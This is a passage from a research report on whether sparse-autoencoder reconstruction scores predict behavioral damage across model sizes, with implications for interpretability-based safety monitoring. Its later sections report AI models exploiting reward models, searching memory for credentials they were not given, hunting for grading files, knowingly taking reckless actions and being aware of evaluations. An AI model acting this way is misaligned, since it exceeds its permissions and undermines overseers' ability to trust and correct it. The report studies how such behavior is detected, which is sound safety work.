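| Lanham and colleagues | Remove all the reasoning | Need for the reasoning | Less need from 13 to 175 billion on seven of eight tests |
| Bentham and colleagues | Remove all the reasoning, and correct for letter preference | Need for the reasoning | Less need in Llama 2; little trend in Pythia DPO |
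| Basu and Chakraborty | Remove one sentence | Need for a particular sentence | No consistent trend; large differences between models |
| Xin | Alter one step | Reliance on what is written | More reliance, up to 14 billion |
| Young | Add a hint to the question | Disclosure of an influence | Almost none |

A model can score high on one property and low on another. It may rely on every line of its reasoning but never mention that a hint led it to that argument. It may also be able to answer without writing out its reasoning, yet follow that reasoning when it does write it.

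Xin's data contain a real case of the second kind. Qwen3-14B solved 58 percent of the two-swap puzzles without writing any steps. When it did write steps and one was altered, it failed to follow the altered step in at most 8 of the 1,800 puzzles. Even if all eight failures were among the 300 two-swap puzzles, it followed the altered step in at least 97 percent of those. The model therefore relied on its written reasoning in many of the puzzles it could solve without it. Xin expects reliance on short chains of thought to fall eventually as models learn to solve such puzzles internally, but that hadn't happened at this size.

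Lanham and colleagues' results are therefore compatible with Xin's. Larger models can need their reasoning less on exam questions they can answer directly, yet follow it closely on puzzles they can't solve without it. A proper test would apply both measures to the same models while varying task difficulty.

Results conflict in a few places where researchers asked the same question. On addition problems, Anthropic's models needed reasoning steadily less as they grew, but among the Llama 2 models, the middle size needed it most. The two methods of judging disclosure also rank the OLMo models differently on how open they are about hints. The first conflict could come from differences between model families or from having only three sizes of Llama 2. The second comes entirely from the scoring, since the models and their responses were the same.

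## How common are inversions?

Nobody seems to have surveyed how often inversions occur, but published tables allow a rough count. Delisle and Tan report FVU and splice cost for four Pythia models and two Gemma 2 models, which gives seven pairs of models from the same family but of different sizes. By our count, total FVU and splice cost rank the two models in opposite orders in two of the seven pairs, and only one of those is an inversion.

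### Seven pairs from two families

Each cell below gives the smaller model's figure, then the larger model's. Lower is better in every column. The last column is splice cost as a share of the model's own loss.

| Pair | Total FVU | Content FVU | Splice cost (nats) | Relative loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-70M, 160M | 0.0204, 0.0103 | 0.113, 0.149 | 0.176, 0.159 | 3.87%, 4.03% |
| Pythia-70M, 1.4B | 0.0204, 0.0086 | 0.113, 0.227 | 0.176, 0.108 | 3.87%, 3.39% |
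| Pythia-70M, 6.9B | 0.0204, 0.0128 | 0.113, 0.284 | 0.176, 0.238 | 3.87%, 8.02% |
| Pythia-160M, 1.4B | 0.0103, 0.0086 | 0.149, 0.227 | 0.159, 0.108 | 4.03%, 3.39% |
| Pythia-160M, 6.9B | 0.0103, 0.0128 | 0.149, 0.284 | 0.159, 0.238 | 4.03%, 8.02% |
| Pythia-1.4B, 6.9B | 0.0086, 0.0128 | 0.227, 0.284 | 0.108, 0.238 | 3.39%, 8.02% |
| Gemma-2-2B, 9B | 0.0467, 0.0667 | 0.208, 0.217 | 0.089, 0.080 | 2.85%, 2.79% |

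The number of disagreements depends on the proxy and on how we measure behavior:

| Proxy | Behavioral measure | Inversions | Reverse inversions | Agreements |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total FVU | Splice cost in nats | 1 | 1 | 5 |
| Total FVU | Relative loss | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Content FVU | Splice cost in nats | 0 | 4 | 3 |
| Content FVU | Relative loss | 0 | 3 | 4 |

Removing PC1 doesn't make FVU comparable between models. When behavior is measured in nats, content FVU (computed without PC1) correctly ranks Pythia-70M and Pythia-6.9B, which total FVU misranks. But content FVU misranks three other Pythia pairs that total FVU ranks correctly, and both metrics fail on Gemma.

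Content FVU produces no inversions here because an inversion requires the proxy to improve, and content FVU is worse for the larger model in all seven pairs. It moves in the opposite direction from behavior whenever the larger model is damaged less. If the sparsity budget had grown with the model instead of staying fixed, content FVU might have fallen in some pairs, making inversions possible.

We repeated the count for the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained with the PC1 bypass. Total FVU disagrees with behavior in two pairs and content FVU disagrees in four, whichever behavioral measure we use. However, the two Gemma models are almost tied on relative loss, at 2.72 and 2.71 percent.

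### How much the count can bear

If the seven pairs were independent, one inversion in seven would give a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.4 to 58 percent for the true rate. The real uncertainty is larger because the six Pythia pairs share four models. Pythia-6.9B appears in three of them, so one unusual SAE could change three results.

Total FVU ranks the Pythia models, from best to worst, as 1.4B, 160M, 6.9B and 70M. Splice cost gives the same order, except that 70M ranks above 6.9B. Two unrelated rankings of four models would agree at least this closely one time in six, so the data don't firmly establish that total FVU tracks behavior within Pythia either. Content FVU disagrees with splice cost on three of the six Pythia pairs, as unrelated rankings would on average.

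Each splice cost comes from a single SAE seed and a fixed training budget, which adds to the uncertainty. The inversion between Pythia-70M and 6.9B would disappear if training the SAEs longer cut the larger model's splice cost by 26 percent and left the smaller model's unchanged. This is plausible because the larger model's dictionary is wider.

The Pythia experiments by mongoobi show that the training budget can strongly affect a count of inversions. The three-model sweep at 10 million tokens compares three pairs of models at each of four sparsity budgets, for 12 comparisons. By our count, variance explained and the patched-loss score disagree in 10 of them, and all 10 are inversions. But longer training removed the inversion between 70M and 410M at $k = 8$. If we add the longer-trained version of that pair to the seven above, total FVU disagrees with behavior in two of eight pairs.

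### Comparing models from different families

The two models in an inversion can come from different families. Delisle and Tan measured nine models in the same way, including GPT-2, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen-2.5-7B, which gives 36 pairs. These families tokenize text differently, so relative loss is the fairer behavioral measure here.

Total FVU disagrees with relative loss in 20 of the 36 pairs, about as often as expected by chance. Nine of the 20 are inversions and 11 are reverse inversions. When loss is measured in nats instead, 18 pairs disagree.

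Eighteen of the 20 disagreements involve a Gemma model or Qwen-2.5-7B. The two Gemma models have the lowest PC1 shares of the nine models, so their total FVU is the highest, but their relative loss is among the lowest. Qwen-2.5-7B has the highest PC1 share and by far the lowest total FVU, but its relative loss is the second highest. The number of disagreements therefore depends heavily on which model families a survey includes.

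Content FVU does better in this larger comparison, disagreeing with relative loss in 12 pairs instead of 20. When loss is measured in nats, the number of disagreements falls only from 18 to 16. Removing PC1 seems to help most when the models' PC1 shares differ greatly, as they do between families. The 36 pairs come from only nine models, so they can't give a precise rate either.

### Released suites with several model sizes

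Several teams have released SAEs for many sizes of one model family. These suites could support a much larger count of inversions, but that count would require a table of each size's FVU and the increase in loss from splicing in the SAE, measured under matched settings.

Google's suite is the broadest. In *Gemma Scope 2*, McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) describe SAEs for five sizes of Gemma 3, from 270 million to 27 billion parameters. They measured FVU and the increase in loss on 2,048 passages of 1,024 tokens, excluding special tokens such as the start-of-text marker. Their technical paper plots the trade-off between sparsity and fidelity for the 1B model, but doesn't tabulate either measure by model size.

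*Qwen-Scope* (Deng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes the SAEs that Alibaba's Qwen team released for seven models. Its account of training gives each SAE's width and sparsity, but not its FVU or the increase in loss.

The third suite covers three sizes of Qwen3 after instruction tuning (extra training to follow users' requests). In *Discovering Millions of Interpretable Features with Sparse Autoencoders*, He, Wang and colleagues (2026) plot variance explained and a loss-based score by layer for the two smaller models. They haven't fully evaluated the SAEs for the largest model.

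| Suite | Subject models | Dictionary width | Features per token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma 3: 270M, 1B, 4B, 12B, 27B | About 16,000 to 1 million, with the same options for every size | 10 to 150 |
| Qwen-Scope | Qwen3: 1.7B, 8B, 30B; Qwen3.5: 2B, 9B, 27B, 35B | 16 per activation dimension, with some at 64 | 50 or 100 |
| Qwen3-Instruct SAE | Qwen3: 1.7B, 4B, 8B | About 16,000 or 65,000, depending on the model | 80 or 160 |

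These differences would affect any comparison by size. At a fixed width, Gemma Scope 2 has fewer features per dimension in larger models. McDougall and colleagues also fine-tuned a few of their SAEs to preserve the model's predictions as well as its activations. Mixing those SAEs with the others could create a disagreement unrelated to model size.

In the Qwen3-Instruct suite, the SAEs for the 1.7B and 4B models share only one setting, a width of about 16,000 with 80 active features. Even at that setting, the amount of training data differs, with 5 billion tokens for the 1.7B model and 7 billion for the 4B model. The SAEs for the 8B model used 9 billion tokens, cover only the first nine layers, and share no setting with those for the 4B model.

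Qwen-Scope, released by Deng and colleagues, includes SAEs for two unusually closely matched models, Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-30B. Both models have 2,048 activation dimensions, and both have SAEs with about 32,000 features and $k = 50$. Comparing them would keep the width, the sparsity budget and the ratio of features to dimensions fixed while the total number of parameters rose more than fifteenfold. The comparison couldn't isolate size completely, because the architectures differ: Qwen3-30B is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token.

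### Disagreements between parts of one model

Two of these suites show the proxy and behavior diverging within a single model. Researchers can train SAEs on the residual stream or on the output of a layer's attention or feed-forward block. McDougall and colleagues found that FVU was roughly the same at all three places, but splicing in a residual-stream SAE consistently raised the loss more than splicing in either of the other two. This is expected, since each block's output is only one part of the residual stream.

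He et al. found a different pattern in Qwen3-4B. SAEs on attention outputs explained a large share of the variance but preserved the model's predictions less well than SAEs at the other two locations. SAEs on the feed-forward outputs of the middle layers explained notably less variance, although feed-forward SAEs as a group preserved predictions better than attention SAEs. In Qwen3-1.7B, doubling the number of active features from 80 to 160 hardly changed the variance explained but generally improved predictions.

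The two suites therefore give different results about which SAEs do the most damage, possibly because the teams used different models, data and scores. But neither team found that variance explained predicted the damage well at different places in a model, and comparing model sizes adds further differences.

### How widespread is the distortion in total FVU?

Delisle and Tan also tested publicly released SAEs for the distortion that PC1 causes. They divided content FVU by total FVU, so a ratio of 1 means no distortion. They used up to 100,000 test tokens for each SAE and followed each suite's own rules for normalization and special tokens. The passages were 128 tokens long, except that the figure below for the Pythia SAE comes from passages of 2,049 tokens.

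| Suite | Subject models tested | SAEs tested | Median ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Scope | Llama-3.1-8B | 6 | 1.02 |
| OpenAI's GPT-2 SAEs | GPT-2 | 2 | 1.03 |
| Gemma Scope | Gemma-2-2B and 9B | 24 | 1.05 |
| Pythia | Pythia-160M | 1 | 1.49 |
| Gemma Scope 2 | Gemma-3-1B | 12 | 2.1 |
| Qwen-Scope, all tokens | Qwen3-8B | 6 | 98.8 |
| Qwen-Scope, extreme activations removed | Qwen3-8B | 6 | 1.03 |

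The distortion is therefore small in three suites, moderate in two and very large in one, unless the researcher filters the test data. Preprocessing explains much of the difference. OpenAI's SAEs normalize each activation before encoding it, and the ratio for one of them is 1.03 on the normalized activations but 10.9 on the original scale.

A suite's median can also hide large differences between layers. In Gemma Scope, the ratio is close to 1.05 in the early and late layers, but 1.25 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B and 1.56 in the middle of Gemma-2-9B. In Gemma Scope 2, it is about 2.1 in the early and middle layers and 1.35 in the late layer.

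The ratio of 98.8 comes mainly from a few tokens on which the SAE fails completely, so it needs a different interpretation from the other figures. Deng and colleagues removed extremely large activations during training, so their SAEs never learned to reconstruct them. They report that these outliers were most common in Qwen3-1.7B and Qwen3-8B, especially on the first token. Delisle and Tan included such activations in the test, and the SAEs failed badly on them. Removing about 0.8 percent of the tokens, or roughly one per passage, brought the ratio close to 1 in the early and middle layers.

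Filtering can also make total FVU look worse. For the middle-layer SAE with $k = 50$, removing the extreme activations raised total FVU from 0.225 to 0.329 because those activations had been inflating the denominator. The same filtering lowered content FVU from 20.8 to 0.337.

The same choice has a large effect on spliced loss. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs for GPT-2 on data without extreme activations and tested them on 64 passages, with three seeds. On ordinary tokens, their total FVU was 0.093, slightly better than the 0.094 of standard SAEs. But splicing in their reconstructions at every token gave the model a loss of 5.32 nats, compared with 4.11 for standard SAEs. Filtering the training data also raised the spliced loss by 0.31 to 0.73 nats in Pythia-1.4B, Qwen-2.5-7B and Gemma-2-2B.

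Measuring FVU on filtered tokens and splice cost on all tokens could therefore produce a disagreement that comes only from the filter. A survey of released SAEs needs to measure both on the same tokens, which should match the ones the SAE was trained to handle.

### Does the distortion change with size?

A high ratio alone doesn't make total FVU rank two models wrongly. If both models have the same ratio, total and content FVU rank them identically. With $R$ as the ratio of content to total FVU, and $S$ and $L$ as the smaller and larger models,

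$$\frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{total},L}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{total},S}} = \frac{\text{FVU}_{\text{content},L}}{\text{FVU}_{\text{content},S}} \times \frac{R_S}{R_L}$$

When content FVU gets worse, total FVU therefore improves only if $R$ grows by a larger factor than content FVU does. Between Pythia-70M and 6.9B, $R$ grows by a factor of 4.0 and content FVU by a factor of 2.5, so total FVU falls.

Gemma Scope is the only suite in the survey with two model sizes. The table compares its SAEs that have about 16,000 features. The two models' SAEs have different numbers of active features, so we estimated the larger model's FVU at the smaller model's sparsity by interpolating on a logarithmic scale.

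| Depth | Active features | Total FVU, 2B | Total FVU, 9B | Content FVU, 2B | Content FVU, 9B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 76 | 0.186 | 0.249 | 0.197 | 0.259 |
| Middle | 82 | 0.206 | 0.205 | 0.257 | 0.318 |
| Late | 72 | 0.248 | 0.283 | 0.259 | 0.297 |

In the early and late layers, the smaller model scores better on both proxies. In the middle layers, the models tie on total FVU, but content FVU is about a quarter higher in the larger model. This may be partly because the larger model's dictionaries have fewer features per dimension. Delisle and Tan don't give splice costs for these released SAEs, so we can't add them to the count.

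In Gemma Scope, without special tokens, the middle-layer ratio rises from 1.25 in Gemma-2-2B to 1.56 in Gemma-2-9B. But in the SAEs that Delisle and Tan trained themselves, with special tokens included, it falls from 4.5 to 3.3. The choice of tokens may therefore determine whether PC1 makes the larger model look better or worse, though the SAEs and the exact layer of the smaller model also differ.

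### What can be said about frequency?

Disagreements between total FVU and behavior are easy to find, even among a few models. But the same-family comparisons include one inversion and one reverse inversion when measured in nats, so they are no evidence that inversions are more common. The results for the image models described earlier also suggest reverse inversions, although that study measured concept matching instead of changes in the model's output.

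These data can't support a percentage for language models in general. The same-family count covers only two families, one layer per model and one SAE recipe. It also includes no model over nine billion parameters, so applying any rate to today's largest models would be a guess.

Gemma Scope 2 could provide a better estimate without anyone training new SAEs. It covers five model sizes, which give ten pairs at each of four relative depths, with the same choices of width and sparsity. McDougall and colleagues also released SAEs trained with extra random seeds for one combination of width and sparsity at these depths, which would show how much of each difference is noise. The pairs would still share models and come from one family, but the largest model would be three times the size of any in the present count.

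## What do inversions imply for results on large models?

The missing data on larger models matters more for claims about large models based entirely on a proxy than for those based on experiments whose results would hold even if the proxy were wrong.

| Claim | Usual evidence | Would an inversion undermine it? | Direct test |
|---|---|---|---|
| The tool captures most of the model | Variance explained or loss recovered | Partly, because the same score can go with more damage in a larger model | Splice cost and changed answers in that model |
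| The method improves with scale | A proxy measured at several sizes | Yes | The same behavioral measures at every size |
| A named feature is real | Description scores and probe accuracy | Only indirectly | Comparison with random features, then edits whose effects the name predicts |
| A feature can detect or change behavior | Cases where the feature was active | No, if researchers tested it on the same model | Error rates on labeled cases, or steering with a control |

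### Capturing most of a model

An inversion is a comparison between two models, so it can't show that either model's score is wrong. But it does mean a threshold chosen on small models may be too lenient for large ones. In the GPT-4 result, for example, the loss-recovered score was high despite serious damage.

In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, published by Anthropic, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained one language model to describe an activation in under 500 tokens and another to rebuild the activation from the description. Together, the two models form a natural language autoencoder. The trained autoencoders explain 60 to 80 percent of the variance in activations from Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6.

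The team rescaled every activation to length one, so two activations can be at most 2 apart. This limits the distortion from massive activations. In the earlier formula, one massive token in 128 gave PC1 a share of 87 percent at a distance of 30, but it gives only 3 percent at a distance of 2. The share would be higher if ordinary activations were very similar. Even with rescaling, variance explained alone doesn't give the splice cost.

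System cards, the reports that laboratories publish on a model's abilities and risks, can give less detail. In the April 2026 card for Claude Mythos Preview, Anthropic lists an SAE among its recurring methods and places it about two thirds of the way through the model. The description doesn't include a reconstruction score or how much worse the model performs when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the original activations. These omissions matter little when researchers use the SAE to find suspicious cases and then examine them in other ways.

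Coverage matters much more when researchers look for a problem and find nothing. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues describe AI agents using different sets of tools to investigate a version of Haiku 3.5 that other researchers had trained to exploit known flaws in reward models, the systems that score answers during training. The SAE had features for individual habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, but none for exploiting reward models, and it didn't reliably help the agents find the cause. Agents with a natural language autoencoder could find the cause without seeing any training data.

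The layer mattered too. That autoencoder was applied just before the middle of the model. Autoencoders applied two thirds of the way through yielded descriptions of specific habits but none that mentioned reward models, so a search at only that layer would have missed the cause. If tools miss more in larger models while their proxy scores improve, a clean result will look more reassuring even though it is weaker evidence that nothing is wrong.

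### Improving with scale

An inversion contradicts the claim that a method works better on larger models, but comparisons between model sizes can be hard to interpret. In the Claude results, Opus 4.6 had lower variance explained than the two Haiku models throughout training, but its autoencoder did best on four of five tests of how informative the descriptions were. Anthropic doesn't publish the models' sizes, but Opus is its larger class, so this resembles a reverse inversion.

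However, those tests measure what a reader can learn from the descriptions, not how well the descriptions preserve the model's behavior. The describer also starts as a copy of the subject model, so a more capable model gets a more capable describer, which may infer more from the same activation. Training budgets also differed, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues warn against reading the results as a controlled comparison across scale.

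*Validity Threats for Foundation Model Research* (König, Pawelczyk et al., 2026) explains why researchers can't settle this question by extrapolating from small models alone. It distinguishes several ways in which an experiment that takes little compute can fail to answer a question that would take much more to test directly. The experiment may lack external validity, meaning that a result on a small model doesn't hold for a large one, or construct validity, meaning that the measured outcome isn't the one the researcher cares about. Someone who uses variance explained on small models to predict behavioral preservation on large ones has to establish both.

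More seeds and more small models give a more precise estimate of the small-scale trend, but only tests on larger models can show whether it continues. König and colleagues cite a case where a trend did continue, and researchers accurately predicted the performance of a 67-billion-parameter model from models trained with a thousandth of the compute. They also point out that an ability that appears only above a certain size can't be studied in smaller models. Their paper is about changes to how models are trained, but the same reasoning applies to interpretability tools.

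In Delisle and Tan's Pythia data, for example, splice cost falls steadily over the three smaller models, and a power law we fitted to those values predicts about 0.08 nats for Pythia-6.9B. The measured value was nearly three times as high. With only one SAE per model, noise or undertraining may explain the jump, but we could not have predicted it from the three smaller models alone.

Checking an interpretability tool at full size is also easier than most of the experiments König and colleagues discuss, because the large model already exists and researchers only need to train the tool and measure its splice cost. Outside researchers can do this for open models, but for closed models they depend on the laboratory to publish the result.

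### Whether a named feature is real

Anthropic's *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024) showed that SAEs could find nameable features in a commercial model, Claude 3 Sonnet. The largest SAE had 34 million features, including some for deception and power-seeking, and the researchers could use features to steer the model. But even when an SAE reconstructs activations well, a feature's name can be wrong, or it can fit a direction that the model doesn't use.

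Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, used artificial activations to test whether SAEs that reconstruct activations well also recover the true features. Each activation had 100 dimensions and combined about 20 features drawn from 3,200 random directions. The SAEs had the right dictionary size and the right number of active features. When some features were much more common than others, as in real models, all four SAE designs explained about 71 percent of the variance, but three of them recovered only 7 to 9 percent of the true features, and the fourth, TopK, recovered 43 percent. Almost all the recovered features were among the most common.

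The team then trained SAEs on real activations while keeping parts of the SAEs random. The table shows results for the middle of Gemma-2-2B with about 160 active features, averaged over three seeds. Each SAE was trained on 500 million tokens and uses BatchTopK, which picks the strongest features across a batch of tokens instead of separately for each token.

| Version of the SAE | Variance explained | Probe accuracy, one feature | Editing score |
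|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| Decoder kept near its random start | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| Decoder fixed at random | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.554 |
| Encoder fixed at random | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.641 |

Korznikov and colleagues conclude that the random baselines match trained SAEs, but no single baseline matches them on every measure. Among the baselines, the one with a fixed decoder has the best probing result, and the one whose decoder is kept near its starting values has the best editing result. Across all their settings, trained SAEs were significantly better in 30 of 30 comparisons on variance explained, 21 of 30 on probing and 20 of 30 on editing. With only three seeds, a nonsignificant difference is weak evidence of a tie.

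Some of the baselines can still learn a lot. Probing uses only the encoder, which trains freely when the decoder is fixed, so a good probe score there isn't surprising. The decoder kept near its start isn't fully random either. Each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction $\mathbf{r}$, so at the limit it can be

$$\mathbf{d} = 0.8\,\mathbf{r} + 0.6\,\mathbf{u}$$

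where $\mathbf{u}$ is any learned direction at right angles to $\mathbf{r}$. Its cosine similarity with the learned direction can therefore reach 0.6, which leaves room for meaningful features.

The fixed encoder is a fairer baseline for probing. Guessing scores 0.5, and the fixed encoder keeps about 60 percent of the trained SAE's advantage over guessing without learning when each feature should activate. With tens of thousands of features to choose from, some will match a concept by chance. The two versions differ more clearly on feature descriptions, where the trained SAE averaged 0.90 and only about 30 percent of the fixed encoder's features scored above 0.7.

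The editing score averages how often an edit changes the intended fact and how often it leaves other facts alone. We estimate that an edit that does nothing would score about 0.5. The trained SAEs scored only 0.51 to 0.53 at a later layer of Gemma-2-2B and in the middle of Llama-3-8B, so the near-ties there mostly show that none of the edits worked well.

Random baselines are especially useful when comparing subject models. Probe accuracy for the trained BatchTopK SAE rises from 0.721 in the middle of Gemma-2-2B to 0.766 in the middle of Llama-3-8B. With a fixed random encoder, it rises more, from 0.638 to 0.713, so the higher score on the larger model is not evidence that the SAE learned better features. The advantage of training shrinks from 0.083 to 0.053, but this could be noise, since the models come from different families and results vary considerably across seeds.

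A small rise in cross-entropy after splicing can't establish that a feature is real either. Korznikov and colleagues found that the two fully fixed versions did only modestly worse than trained SAEs on this measure. A reconstruction can preserve behavior without using the model's own features. To support a feature's name, researchers have to change the feature and check for the specific effect they would expect if the name were right.

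### Detecting and changing behavior

In the June 2026 system card for Claude Sonnet 5, Anthropic writes that the model's internal representations seem largely able to distinguish evaluations from real use, and that this awareness has had only modest effects on behavior so far. A probe can support the first claim by itself, because that claim is about what information is available in the representations, but the second claim needs behavioral evidence.

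In the June 2026 card for Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic makes the stronger claim that Mythos 5 is aware that some of its reckless actions are transgressive while it carries them out. An inversion wouldn't affect this claim, which depends on whether the features or descriptions behind it mean what researchers think they mean, not on how well a tool reconstructs activations.

Steering experiments on Mythos Preview show why a feature's label isn't enough to predict its effect on behavior. In one transcript, a feature labeled "unsafe and risky code" was active while the model searched a computer's memory for credentials it hadn't been given. Anthropic found that weakening the feature reduced the searching, as one would expect if it contributed to the behavior. But strengthening it also reduced the searching, because the model more often stopped and refused. The researchers suspect that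 such features represent both the action and its wrongness. Someone who tested only one direction would have misunderstood the feature's role.

These effects may not carry over to another version of the model. Anthropic found that the causal effects of individual features often changed during the later stages of training, and most of these analyses used early versions of Mythos Preview. If effects change within one model's training, there is little reason to assume they stay the same across models of different sizes.

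The same card describes a monitoring system that does not rely on labels alone. It flagged training transcripts in which a chosen feature reached the top 1 percent of a reference set. A Claude-based process then grouped the transcripts and removed uninteresting cases, and people reviewed the most worrying groups. One flagged transcript showed the model searching for files that would reveal how its task was graded. In such cases, the transcript itself is the evidence, regardless of the SAE's reconstruction score.

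Detection is harder to test when the target is a belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues wanted to know whether Opus 4.6 suspects it is being tested when it doesn't say so. They couldn't observe the belief, so they changed conditions that should affect it. They compared evaluations with real use, steered the model toward or away from evaluation awareness, and rewrote test prompts to look more realistic. The measured awareness mostly moved as expected.

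The absolute rates are less certain. The researchers counted a transcript as showing test awareness if the description of any of 50 sampled tokens mentioned a test. This rule also flagged 2 of 50 ordinary coding transcripts. Both were conversations about designing evaluations, so they were false alarms or close to it. The researchers took this 4 percent as a rough noise floor and found rates above 5 percent on 10 of 16 evaluations. But with only 50 transcripts, we calculate that the true floor could be anywhere from 0.5 to 14 percent. The researchers advise using the measure only for comparisons.

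Researchers can test more directly whether an intervention changes behavior. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* (2025) covers experiments that suppressed the model's internal representations of evaluation awareness. According to Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (December 2025), the measured rate of misaligned behavior had dropped to zero on Anthropic's existing tests, but rose to about 8 percent after the intervention. *A Pragmatic Vision* also notes that researchers must rule out side effects of steering. A random vector of equal strength is a useful control, and Fraser-Taliente and colleagues used one when they edited Opus 4.6's representation of which answers would earn a reward.

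### Reconstruction error or success on tasks?

Google DeepMind's team argues that researchers should judge interpretability methods by their results on tasks. The team spent much of 2024 on SAEs and now thinks it would have learned faster by testing them on tasks than by improving the trade-off between reconstruction and sparsity. It objects to the loss recovered metric mainly because nobody knows how to infer what an SAE can do from a given error. Perfect reconstruction would be informative but is unrealistic.

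Results on tasks were clearer. For example, the team had predicted that probes on SAE features would work better on unfamiliar data than ordinary probes, but this was mostly false. The team therefore reduced its work on SAEs, though it still considers them useful for discovering things researchers wouldn't have thought to look for.

A task can also be a poor substitute for the real goal. The team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as a model writing that it should lie. It would do well on a test full of such admissions but fail on strategic deception. A larger model may also write such admissions less often, so a good task score on a small model needs checking at the larger size, just as a reconstruction score does.

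Leo Gao, first author of the GPT-4 study, defends the more ambitious goal of fully understanding neural networks in *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*. Gao argues that people who know why a method works can better tell when it will stop working, which is what extrapolating to larger models requires. Gao also wants increasingly strict tests of whether an explanation is faithful. Every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests researchers can devise, so for now they have to use weaker ones. One commenter replied that full understanding is probably unattainable, because it would require ruling out hidden structure anywhere in the model that could invalidate an explanation.

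In *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, Yogesh argues that the task-based approach mixes two goals, understanding the model and improving a measured result, and that researchers should commit to one. Yogesh also warns that a tool that describes activations in words may invent the thoughts it is supposed to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did find that their descriptions often contained false details about the text, although broad themes were more reliable.

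Still, an unreliable tool can produce hypotheses that researchers test in other ways. An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The tool's descriptions suggested that the model had inferred early on that the user's first language was Russian. This led researchers to suspect faulty training data, and they found examples in which someone had translated the prompt into English but left the answer in the original language. The discovery doesn't depend on how much variance the tool explained.

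There is also a good case for keeping reconstruction scores. They take little compute because they don't require running the rest of the model, and they often work well within one model. Variance explained was the only measure that separated trained SAEs from random baselines in every comparison by Korznikov and colleagues. It also ranked Chanin's four similar SAEs in the same order for every seed. As variance explained rose during training of the Claude autoencoders, descriptions generally became more informative, though sometimes only slightly. For example, Opus 4.6 improved from 83 to 86 percent on one classification test.

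Researchers can reasonably use reconstruction scores to choose among settings for one subject model, then test the chosen tool on the behavior of interest. Using the same scores to compare models of different sizes causes problems.

### What to report when comparing sizes

Each item below would expose a failure described in this report.

- **Original and spliced loss for every model, in nats.** Readers can then calculate both splice cost and relative loss, which disagree about Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M.
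- **The share of most likely tokens that change after the splice.** Averages can hide changed decisions, as they did in the compressed models.
- **Content FVU and the exact test tokens.** Total FVU hid the content error in Qwen-2.5-7B and changed with passage length in Pythia-160M.
- **Results at two or more training budgets.** Longer training removed the first Pythia inversion.
- **Dictionary width, sparsity budget and activation dimensions.** A fixed sparsity budget put the larger Pythia models at a disadvantage.
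- **Variation between seeds for the proxy and for behavior.** The reverse inversion between the two Gemma models could be noise.
- **Random baselines at every size.** Probe accuracy can be higher on a larger model even when the encoder is random.
- **Every pair, layer and setting tested, without pooling them into one average.** Some pairs will disagree by chance, and pooling can create or hide a disagreement.
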